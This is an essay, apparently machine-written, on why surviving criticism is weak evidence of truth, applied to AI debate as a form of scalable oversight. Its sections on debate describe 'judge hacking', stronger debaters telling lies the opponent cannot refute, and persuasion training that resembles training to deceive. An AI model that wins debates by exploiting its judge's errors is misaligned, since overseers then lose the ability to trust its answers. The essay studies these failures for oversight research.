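# Why surviving public criticism is weak evidence of correctness, and what this means for AI oversight by debate

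## How criticism is supposed to reveal error, in public and in AI debate

People often treat a claim as sound because it has been open to criticism and nobody has refuted it. This old habit is sensible in many settings, and scientific journals and online forums both rely on it. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a formal version, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. How strongly surviving criticism supports a claim depends on who criticised it and whether observers could tell if the criticism succeeded.

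Suppose someone posts an analysis on a town's online forum, arguing that new speed cameras cut road injuries by a third. One commenter objects that injuries were already falling before the cameras went up. Another says the analysis leaves out the side streets that drivers now use to avoid the cameras. The poster replies that the appendix answers both points, and no one responds. A week later, a town councillor reads the thread and has to decide how far to believe the claim, though she doesn't have the crash records and couldn't follow the appendix.

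The claim about the cameras has *survived*, meaning that it has been open to criticism and people still generally think it stands. The poster's reply is a *claim of rebuttal*, a statement that someone has answered a criticism, whether or not anyone has. The reply may well be true, but the councillor cannot tell whether it is.

### Mill and Popper on open contest

The classic argument for trusting opinions that survive criticism is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was arguing against censorship, and he considered a fair objection, that governments always act on fallible judgement and so may also suppress opinions they feel sure are false. He replied that presuming an opinion true because it has withstood every chance to contest it is very different from presuming it true in order to prevent the contest. Mill thought people are entitled to act on an opinion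 only if others are free to contradict it. He held that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it, and that the beliefs with the best warrant rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

Mill reckoned that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge at all, and the hundredth is only comparatively capable. Still, he thought people could correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. His argument therefore requires more than the absence of a ban on criticism. Mill wanted objections to come from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them". He also noticed that social stigma can keep dissenters quiet without any law, so that their opinions never get a thorough hearing.

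Mill also considered a suggestion close to the councillor's predicament, that ordinary people can trust the experts to have answered any objections. He replied that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it is not. In the forum thread, the objectors had that chance and did not use it. Mill wrote only that when nobody takes up a challenge, or someone tries and fails, we are "far enough from certainty still", though we have done the best that human reason allows.

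The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the idea a stricter form. No number of observations can prove a universal law, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it, so the productive thing to do with a theory is to try to refute it. On his view, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a theory that has withstood rigorous testing has earned a high measure of "corroboration", and scientists may keep it provisionally until a test refutes it or a better theory replaces it. Popper thought of the testing as a social process. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which the blog idiolect reprints in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he credits scientific objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and gives little weight to any one scientist's efforts to be impartial. He also sets the condition that everyone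 who has learned the technique can repeat the experiment and judge the result. A physicist reading a rival's paper meets that condition, at least in principle, but the councillor does not.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that a theory earns no credit merely because nobody has yet falsified it, since anyone can construct any number of theories compatible with the accepted facts. Credit depends on how severe the tests were. The hypothesis that all crows are black has far more confirming instances than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, but Popper judged Millikan's hypothesis better corroborated because it had run a much greater risk of failing.

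Popper went further and denied that passing tests shows a theory to be true, or even probable. Corroboration summarizes how a theory has fared up to now, and a later test can reverse it, whereas the truth of a theory does not change over time. Probability is also the wrong measure, because a theory cannot become more probable by saying more. A forecast of rain at noon tomorrow says more than a forecast of rain at some point in the next seven days, so it is riskier, and no evidence can make it the more probable of the two. Popper concluded that degree of corroboration cannot be a kind of probability. In a 1972 addendum he restated that the record of tests can justify preferring one theory to its rivals, but never the belief that the theory is true or probably true.

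Many people will find this too strong. Anyone who drives over a bridge relies on well-tested mechanics continuing to hold, and it seems odd to say that the tests gave no reason to expect that. Popper called this practical preference for well-tested theories risky but rational. One can reject his view of probability, and calculate how much survival should raise the probability of a claim, while accepting his narrower point that survival matters only to the extent that the attempts at refutation were severe.

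Popper's account of how testing ends also bears on AI debate. Testing has to stop somewhere, at reports of observation that researchers agree to accept, and he compared that agreement to a jury's verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that a statement need not be true merely because the jury has accepted it, which is why the law allows courts to quash verdicts.

### Scalable oversight and the 2018 debate proposal

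AI developers commonly train systems on human judgement. A person scores what the system did, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. This works when the person can recognise good work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Few people could work out the motor commands, but anyone can see whether the flip succeeded. The approach becomes unreliable when the system's answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to detect. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge the work of a more capable AI system. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), such methods must remain reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

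An obvious remedy is to train a system both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers. But its criticisms may be mistaken, as may the objections to them, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed turning this regress into a contest called *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other and a *judge*, the person or weaker model that reads the exchange, decides who is right. The simplest version has two debaters and works as follows.

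1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each aims to make its own win as likely as possible.

The debater who gives and defends an answer is the *proposer*, and the one who examines or attacks it is the *critic*. In the 2018 version, each debater can play both parts, defending its own answer and attacking the other's. The basic arrangement has changed little since then. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), two AI debaters still alternate arguments before a human judge, who decides whether the transcript proves the answer.

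The verdict is also a training reward, which makes a winning debater more likely to argue that way again. The opponent can be a copy of the same network, so it improves along with the debater, as happens when programs learn Go by playing themselves. Because people are too slow to judge every training debate, the proposal has a second model learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer without a debate, having learned to give answers that hold up against an opponent. A user would then be relying on criticism made during training, about other questions.

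In the paper's worked example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step a judge might have felt ready to decide and been wrong, because they had forgotten about passports or had never heard of the expedited service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and gives up. The winning statement has survived criticism in the sense that a motivated opponent has stopped contesting it.

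The two debaters follow a single line of argument and leave most of the relevant considerations unspoken. Irving and colleagues compared this with Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better. The comparison assumes that each player picks the most damaging reply available. It also depends on a rule that differs from ordinary competitive debating, where a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's points unanswered. Under the rule in *AI safety via debate*, a debater only has to expose a flaw in one of those points. Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find this unintuitive and would then need explicit instruction. A judge who hears one moving argument and one weak one may go on believing the moving one even after the weak one is exposed as misleading.

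The case for debate depends on the paper's premise that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater trained to win should do best by being honest. The hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that this will be an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An argument from complexity theory supports this hope when the judges are idealised. The paper describes whether the premise holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

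"AI safety via debate" reports informal evidence from a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to support each lie with another, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. The paper reports that lying was extremely difficult once players knew how the game worked.

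They also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few inked pixels chosen at random. Given six such pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one named in advance. The honest side won on 88.9% of images, where a win meant beating the liar on all nine possible false digits. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games.

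The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. According to *AI safety via debate*, this was likely because the rules let players reveal inked pixels but not blank ones. An honest player therefore could not show a gap where an 8 would have ink.

These results are encouraging for the premise, but in both games the dispute ends in something the judge can see directly and neither side can fake. The paper makes this requirement explicit, noting that it is useless to debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The thread about speed cameras has nothing comparable to reveal, or at least nothing the councillor could interpret.

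### Consultancy, the comparison condition

When a judge does well after watching a debate, the opponent may have helped, or the judge may simply have learned something from hearing a knowledgeable system talk. To separate these effects, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and no opponent replies. The judge may question the consultant, but any probing has to come from the judge, who knows less. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the consultancy baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023).

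Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. If consultants were nearly always right, a judge could score well by believing everything, and the score would mostly measure the consultant's honesty. When consultants are wrong half the time, their recommendation alone gives no information about which answer is right, so the judge has to rely on the arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that, under this condition, experiments with both human and AI judges have found lower accuracy in consultancy than in debate. Debate might compare less favorably if consultants were usually right.

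### Where the inference can fail

Criticism can reveal an error only if someone points the error out. On a public forum, people choose whether to object, and the person who knows the relevant fact may never see the thread. AI debate partly solves this by appointing a critic and rewarding it for winning, but the critic may still be unable to find the flaw. *AI safety via debate* warns that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute, and recommends self-play partly to keep the two sides evenly matched.

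The judge must then be able to check whether a claim has been rebutted. "AI safety via debate" (2018) describes a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, which the debaters narrow down to one small logical step. The paper predicts that readers will feel uneasy about whether a person could judge that step, and leaves the question to experiment.

Finally, a declaration of victory may persuade people even if the argument behind it is weak. Writing "The appendix answers both points" takes the poster little effort. This is a greater concern in AI debate because training rewards whatever wins, and *AI safety via debate* concedes that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. Researchers now call one form of this failure *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than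 by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists prior beliefs, intuitions and biases among the weaknesses in human judgement that advanced systems may learn to exploit.

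## How much survival should raise the probability that a claim is correct

Survival supports a claim only if correct claims survive more often than wrong ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is correct by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is wrong. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at even odds, or 50%, and sees evidence with a ratio of 4 should end at 4 to 1, or 80%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the odds.

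When the evidence is survival, the top of the ratio is fairly easy to guess. Most correct claims survive, though a few go under because a critic makes a mistake and the audience believes it. Suppose that 95% survive. The bottom of the ratio takes more thought. For criticism to expose a wrong claim, four things have to happen:

1. A competent critic looks closely at the claim (probability *a*).
2. Having looked, the critic finds the flaw (*d*).
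3. Having found it, the critic publishes it (*p*).
4. The audience recognises it as a flaw (*r*).

The *detection rate*, the probability that criticism exposes a wrong claim, is the product *a·d·p·r*, so a wrong claim survives with probability 1 − *a·d·p·r*. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For instance, *r* applies only to flaws that somebody found and published, which are probably easier to explain than the average flaw.

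The table works through two cases for a reader who starts at 50%. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Casual scrutiny | Intensive scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Critic looks (*a*) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Critic finds the flaw (*d*) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Critic publishes it (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Audience recognises it (*r*) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate | 6% | 77% |
| Wrong claims that survive | 94% | 23% |
| Correct claims that survive | 95% | 95% |
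| Likelihood ratio of survival | 1.01 | 4.2 |
| Belief after survival | 50% | 81% |

Under casual scrutiny, none of the four steps has an absurdly low success rate. For example, half of all claims get a competent reader, and the audience recognises a published flaw 60% of the time. But all four steps succeed for only 6 in 100 wrong claims, so wrong claims survive almost as often as correct ones, and survival barely moves the reader's belief from 50%. Intensive scrutiny raises it to about 81%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of error even though three of the four steps work 95% of the time. For survival alone to raise a reader's belief from 50% to 95%, each step would have to succeed almost 99% of the time.

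Because the factors multiply, the detection rate can never exceed the smallest of them. If the audience recognises a flaw only 60% of the time, 40% of wrong claims survive even when critics examine every claim, find every flaw and publish every criticism. Survival then raises the probability that a claim is correct to only about 70%. AI debate brings *a* and *p* close to 1 by appointing a critic. Setting both to 1 in the casual case raises the detection rate from 6% to 24%, and the probability that a surviving claim is correct to 56%. Any further gain has to come from a critic that finds more flaws or a judge that recognises more of them.

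How likely a claim is to be correct after surviving criticism also depends on how likely it was beforehand. Surviving intensive scrutiny raises the probability of one claim from 90% to 97%, but raises that of a more surprising claim from 10% to only 32%, so the surprising claim is still more likely wrong than right.

We can use the same figures to calculate how much an apparent refutation should lower the probability that a claim is correct. Under intensive scrutiny, a rejected claim has only a 6% chance of being correct. Under casual scrutiny, it still has a 45% chance, because the audience rejects correct claims almost as often as wrong ones (5% versus 6%). If an audience rejected correct claims more often than wrong ones, surviving its criticism would make a claim less likely to be correct. This could happen on a forum whose members attack unwelcome truths more often than popular errors.

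### Critics with the same blind spot

Adding critics can make a flaw much more likely to be caught, even if each critic is mediocre, provided they catch or miss it independently. For example, if each of ten independent critics has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, all ten will miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The calculation depends on whether critics miss flaws independently. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to all ten critics, and that each critic catches 20% of the rest. Together they miss 38% of flaws, which is the invisible 30% plus 11% of the remaining 70%. Doubling the number of critics to twenty would cut the misses to about 1% if they were independent, but only to 31% if they share the blind spot, and no number of critics could cut them below 30%. Even if every other step worked perfectly, a claim's survival against those twenty critics could raise a reader's probability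 that it is correct from 50% to at most 76%.

Critics with the same training or the same data tend to miss the same errors. Everyone who checks the speed-camera analysis might use the same police records. If those records omit injuries that nobody reported to the police, a tenth check of the arithmetic adds very little, and one critic with hospital data would be more useful than all ten. Debate by self-play carries the same risk because the critic is a copy of the proposer, so a flaw that the proposer can't see is presumably hard for the critic to see too.

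### Filters on what the reader sees

So far we have assumed that the reader knows whether the claim survived criticism. Usually the reader relies on what other people chose to say, which can introduce a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because someone filtered the cases or arguments before the reader saw them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

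If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, a true report of three heads makes it 89% likely that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head, the same report means the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to 6%. If the speaker wants people to believe the coin favours heads, and truthfully names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%, because even a coin that favours tails gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time.

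"Nobody has refuted this" is also an announcement shaped by several filters, one of which is whether people choose to criticise at all. The traffic engineer who could see what is wrong with the camera analysis may be busy, or may not want to embarrass a colleague. Dull and obscure claims survive easily because *a* is tiny for them. Survival is stronger evidence of correctness when many capable people had a reason to attack the claim.

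Criticism may also fail to reach the reader. If the engineer refuted the analysis on a different website, or a moderator deleted the comment, the councillor will think the claim has survived. For her, *r* is the probability that the criticism reaches her and that she recognises it as sound, which may be far lower than for specialists.

Advocates also choose which survivors to advertise. Suppose a supporter of speed cameras posts ten analyses, all concluding that cameras cut injuries, and each receives intensive scrutiny. If cameras in fact do nothing, each analysis has a 77% chance of being exposed as wrong, but the chance that at least one survives is 93% if the outcomes are independent. The supporter then shows the councillor only one survivor. If she knows that ten were posted but not how the other nine fared, she should raise her probability that cameras cut injuries from 50% to about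 52%. She would raise it to 81% if she didn't know about the other nine.

Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss any argument one dislikes, because a fact that a biased person selected is still a fact. He also describes the theory behind adversarial courts, which is that the court sees all the evidence because either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece. He thinks that two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two possible answers, but do worse when a question has many sides or its answer is hard to find. The 2018 debate proposal rests on a similar hope and is probably open to the same objection.

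A critic's silence can also be informative. Replying to a comment on the original posting, Yudkowsky (2007) considers someone paid to argue that a box contains a diamond. Each good point raises the listener's probability a little, but the probability drops when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows that no more points are coming. The same reasoning applies to someone attacking a claim. If a determined opponent with full access to the crash data makes two feeble objections and stops, better objections probably do not exist, and belief in the claim should rise. It should rise less if two passers-by make the same objections and stop, because they may simply have lost interest.

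### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the everyday version of this inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) sets out the five conditions under which Goldberg thinks such a belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge if true. Some source must cover the subject, be reliable at finding and reporting the facts, have had enough time to do so, and have stayed silent. The person drawing the inference must also be in a position to receive a report if one came.

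These conditions closely match the product formula, and the one about time adds something the formula leaves out. Each factor is a probability *by a certain date*. A week after the camera analysis appears, *a* may be close to zero even if several experts will eventually read it.

*Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, a 2022 newspaper column by Goldberg, describes how the inference goes wrong. Goldberg mentioned to a friend that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend, who followed the news, denied it because he thought he would have heard, but the news had paid the subject little attention. Someone who has heard nothing about the Eiffel Tower collapsing can safely conclude that it still stands, but can conclude very little from hearing nothing about conditions in the local prison, especially now that many local newspapers have closed. Goldberg also attributes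 the mistake to people's tendency to treat whatever comes to mind easily as true, which leads them to keep the belief they already had when they hear nothing to the contrary.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends the idea from news to objections. He is responding to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that laypeople are entitled to trust experts only if the experts publicly answer even bad objections. Levy thinks a layperson can often dismiss an objection without seeing an answer, by reasoning that a good objection would have had an effect by now. This reasoning works only if experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved it, they would have changed their minds if it was good enough, and the layperson would have heard about the change.

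In the formula, this replaces the reader's own ability to recognise a flaw with the experts' ability, plus a channel that carries news of their verdict. That is a large improvement where the channel exists, but Levy grants that it often doesn't. For example, a viewer may have read that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees, then see a video arguing for 2.45 to 3.98. Nobody would report so small a revision widely, so the viewer cannot infer anything from not having heard of it. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy thinks the inference does work for the broad outlines of the science behind public policy, but a claim about one town's speed cameras seems closer to the Santorini case.

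He also accepts that whether this kind of support exists depends on how reliable the experts and the media are. This has an uncomfortable consequence, because someone who uses the inference to dismiss good objections to bad science may feel exactly like someone who uses it to defend good science against bad objections.

### Arguments from ignorance

Since John Locke, textbooks have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet people accept other arguments of the same form, such as that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn (2004) proposed that probabilities explain the difference, and that the textbook examples are weak arguments of a legitimate kind.

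Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, work this out for drug testing. Let *n* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Let *l* be its selectivity, the probability that it shows none if the drug is harmless, and let *h* be the prior probability that the drug is toxic. After a clean test, the probability that the drug is harmless is

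*l*(1 − *h*) / [*l*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *n*)*h*].

Survival is a clean test in this sense. Sensitivity corresponds to the detection rate, and selectivity to the share of correct claims that survive. The figures for intensive scrutiny (*n* = 0.77, *l* = 0.95, *h* = 0.5) give the same 81%. The argument for ghosts fails because nobody has a test that would reveal their absence, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

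Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) consider a version that fits public criticism even better in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* Someone organising a staff picnic says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, that gives no reason to expect Smith. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. A railway timetable is an extreme case because it lists every stop, so the train does not stop at a station that is missing from it. In a forum thread, an unknown number of people have not read the claim, so a lack of objections is weaker evidence.

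People seem to have some sense of this. In one of their experiments, 72 students rated how convincing they found arguments based on information that a source did or did not contain, on a scale from 0 to 10. The sources were a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments from missing information were always weaker than a plain positive statement, but the size of the gap depended on the source. For example, students found it more convincing to conclude that a book was in the library because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.2) than to conclude that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as there (4.0). In another experiment, 73 students and staff read short dialogues. Evidence from a reliable source scored 5.6 on average, and evidence from an unreliable one scored 3.2.

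Those participants knew which source had reported nothing and had a fair idea of how complete such a source usually is, whereas someone reading a thread has to guess who checked the claim.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar condition without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Her *severity requirement*, stated in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), is that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. She took the word "severe" from Popper but thinks he never gave an adequate account of severity.

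Popper's followers hold that it is reasonable to believe whichever theory has best survived serious criticism. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, replies that the best survivor may have faced hardly any test. It may be the first theory anyone proposed, or its rivals may have been tested even less severely. When people hear "surviving serious criticism", they imagine scrutiny that would almost certainly have found an error if there were one. Mayo accuses Popper's followers of a bait and switch, because they use that picture to win agreement and then deny that their tests are reliable at finding errors.

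Popper also asked that critics make sincere efforts to overthrow the theory. Mayo denies that sincerity is enough, and the product formula shows why. Sincere critics are more likely to look hard and to publish, which raises *a* and *p*, but *d* is still low if they lack the right data or training.

She also criticizes likelihood ratios, at least as many statisticians use them. In a common test, researchers compare how well two hypotheses fit the data and treat the better fit as strong evidence. The result is the same whether they chose the hypothesis in advance or searched the data for one that fit. Researchers who try many analyses and report the most impressive will therefore often find strong "evidence" for an effect that does not exist, much as the camera supporter with ten analyses usually has one that survives.

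This objection applies to a reader who scores the arguments in a thread by how well they fit the claim, without asking how they came to be there. The calculation at the start of this section avoids the objection because it uses the claim's survival as evidence, and the probability that a wrong claim would survive already depends on how thoroughly critics searched and on what the advocate left out.

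Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one of its rivals. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white by an infinite ratio, but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. The same mistake is easy to make with the speed camera thread. Even if injuries were not already falling, as one commenter suggested they were, the analysis could still be wrong for a reason nobody in the thread has thought of. The denominator of the likelihood ratio therefore has to cover every way the claim could be wrong.

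Mayo would report how well critics had probed the claim, without assigning it a probability. She therefore wouldn't need the 50% prior, which is arbitrary in the worked cases. But her report would be less useful to a councillor who has to decide how to vote.

### Failed searches for an alternative

For decades before an experiment could test it, particle physicists were confident of the Higgs mechanism, the leading explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, in part because nobody could find another account that fitted the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, the philosophers Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask whether such confidence can be rational.

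They argue that failing to find an alternative makes it more likely that few exist, which in turn makes it more likely that the theory in hand is "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The proof needs assumptions that most people would grant. It assumes that having more alternatives never makes scientists less likely to find one, and never makes the present theory more likely to be adequate. It also assumes that a failed search affects the probability that the theory is adequate only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. Under these assumptions, a failed search must raise the probability that the theory is adequate for anyone who is unsure how many alternatives there are. This holds even for someone who thinks there might be infinitely many, as long as they are not certain of it.

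It shows only that the probability rises, and the rise may be very small. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search for alternatives also supports another explanation, that the problem is too hard for present-day science. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several, and has a 90% chance of being adequate in the first case and 30% in the second. In either case, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are several alternatives, scientists miss them all 20% of the time on an easy problem and 90% of the time on a hard one. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 60% to 69%, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard by more, from 50% to 61%.

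Van Basshuysen (2015), writing as an empiricist, objects that the proof begs the question, since it can persuade only those who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that scientists who report that a theory has no alternatives have already judged and rejected its rivals, so the report is only as good as the criteria they used. Likewise, saying that a claim has survived public criticism means that someone judged the criticisms and thought they failed.

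Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, show that the mathematics for missing alternatives also covers arguments from ignorance in general, including arguments from missing objections. They caution that a person who has met no good argument against a claim may also have met no good argument for it, and has to take both facts into account. Nobody in the thread refuted the camera analysis, but nobody replicated it with other data either.

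Supporters of the no-alternatives argument concede that it is not enough on its own. According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), scientists may have failed to find alternatives because they were not diligent or clever enough, and other evidence has to make that unlikely. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats the requirement that at least two kinds of argument be used together. One of the other kinds considers whether theories that scientists trusted on similar grounds in the past later passed their tests.

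Goldberg, Hahn and Oaksford, Mayo, and Dawid and colleagues differ over probability, but they agree that silence supports a claim only to the extent that a flaw or a rival, if there were one, would probably have come to light. How probable that is depends on the particular community of critics and has to be investigated for each one.

### Measuring a detection rate with planted errors

The most direct method is for someone who knows the right answers to plant wrong claims among genuine ones and count how many the critics expose. Medical journals have tried this on their own peer reviewers by sending them manuscripts with deliberate mistakes.

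A good design also records the step at which each error slipped through. Suppose an editor plants 50 errors. A competent critic reads 30 of them closely, notices 12, and publishes 8, and the audience accepts 5 of those criticisms. The detection rate is 10%, and the four factors are 0.6, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.63, so the largest proportional loss is in noticing the flaw. The editor should also plant some correct but surprising claims, to learn how often criticism discredits a true claim. Fifty errors give only a rough estimate, since 5 exposures out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%.

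The rate at which critics catch planted errors can be higher or lower than the rate at which they catch real ones. Critics who suspect a test look harder than usual, and an error inserted into a sound analysis may be easier or harder to spot than one that arose naturally. A worse problem occurs when the person planting the errors shares a blind spot with the critics. That person won't plant the errors the critics would miss, so the measured rate will be too high.

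In debate experiments, experimenters plant an error when they assign one debater a wrong answer. They can then count how often the judge rejects that answer, which measures *d* and *r* together. This requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know, but developers want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody can check.

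## When a reader cannot tell whether a rebuttal succeeded

The councillor reading the speed-camera thread can see that people objected and that the poster replied, but she can't tell whether the reply works. This lowers *r*, the chance that the audience recognises a flaw, in the formula for the detection rate. Computer scientists and philosophers who study argument have worked out how much depends on judging whether a reply works, and what people might do if they can't.

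### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

In *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung described how to work out which arguments stand in a dispute without looking at their content. Each argument is a point, and an arrow runs from B to A if B attacks A. An argument is acceptable, relative to a set of arguments, if the set contains a counter-attack on everything that attacks it. To reach the most cautious verdict, a reader accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and rejects whatever they attack. The reader then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

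Part of the thread looks like this:

- A: The cameras cut injuries by a third.
- B: Injuries were already falling, so the cameras may have done nothing.
- C: The appendix allows for the earlier fall.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. B was the only attack on A, so A stands too. Without C's attack, B would stand and A would fall.

C stands in both versions. The appendix may adjust for an earlier fall in injuries, but use the national trend when injuries in this town were falling faster. C would then be true but would not answer B. The councillor could open the appendix, confirm that the adjustment is there, and still reach the wrong verdict on A.

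Dung's method starts with the arrows already drawn, so someone who understands the subject has to draw them. The poster drew two that favour the analysis by writing that the appendix answers both points. An AI judge also relies on an arrow drawn by someone else when it summarises a critic's objection without checking it.

A reader who is unsure whether a rebuttal succeeded can assign a probability to its success. Suppose a claim faces five objections, any one of which would refute it if unanswered, and each reply has a 90% chance of succeeding. If the replies succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is only about 59%.

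The verdict also covers only the arguments made so far. If a traffic engineer adds D, that the appendix uses the wrong years, then C falls, B stands again and A falls. A good reply to D would restore A. In a chain like this, the claim stands whenever the latest argument is on its side. Dung introduced his theory with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and on a forum the last word may go to whoever has the most time to post.

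Sometimes each side says the other has misunderstood, so the criticism B and the rebuttal C attack each other. Two positions are then defensible: accepting B alone, or accepting C and the original argument A. The cautious procedure accepts nothing, because every argument is attacked. A bystander who can't judge the content has only these attacks to go on when choosing between the two positions.

### Winning a discussion and being right

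The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded pragma-dialectics, which treats argument as a discussion between someone who holds a standpoint and someone who doubts it. Their *Argumentation, Communication, and Fallacies* (1992) gives ten rules for such discussions. The ninth requires the defender to withdraw the standpoint if the defence fails, and the other party to withdraw the doubt if the defence succeeds conclusively.

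The rule sets out what the two parties owe each other. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst count it as a fallacy to conclude that a standpoint is true because someone has defended it successfully. A defence only has to succeed from starting points that both parties accepted, and those may be false. If everyone in the thread trusts the police records, even a flawless defence shows only what follows from those records. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also reject the inference that a standpoint is false because its defence failed. For example, a bad analysis of speed cameras doesn't show that speed cameras are useless.

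The rule works only if the parties agree on whether the defence succeeded, and a bystander can also use their agreement as evidence. If the commenter who mentioned the earlier fall had replied that the appendix dealt with it, the councillor would have learned a good deal, because the commenter knew what the objection meant and people seldom enjoy conceding. In the actual thread nobody replied, which could mean that the commenters accepted the defence or that they lost interest.

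When neither side concedes, the practical outcome depends on who had to prove what. The philosopher Douglas Walton made this central to his account of arguments from ignorance, notably in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996). A criminal court acquits if the prosecution has not proved guilt, and it need not find the defendant innocent. People who handle guns treat a gun as loaded unless they know it is not, because wrongly assuming it is unloaded could kill someone. Walton thinks such reasoning is often sound but yields only a presumption, which people can act on unless better evidence overturns it. The reasoning becomes fallacious when someone presents the presumption as a finding or shifts the burden of proof without justification.

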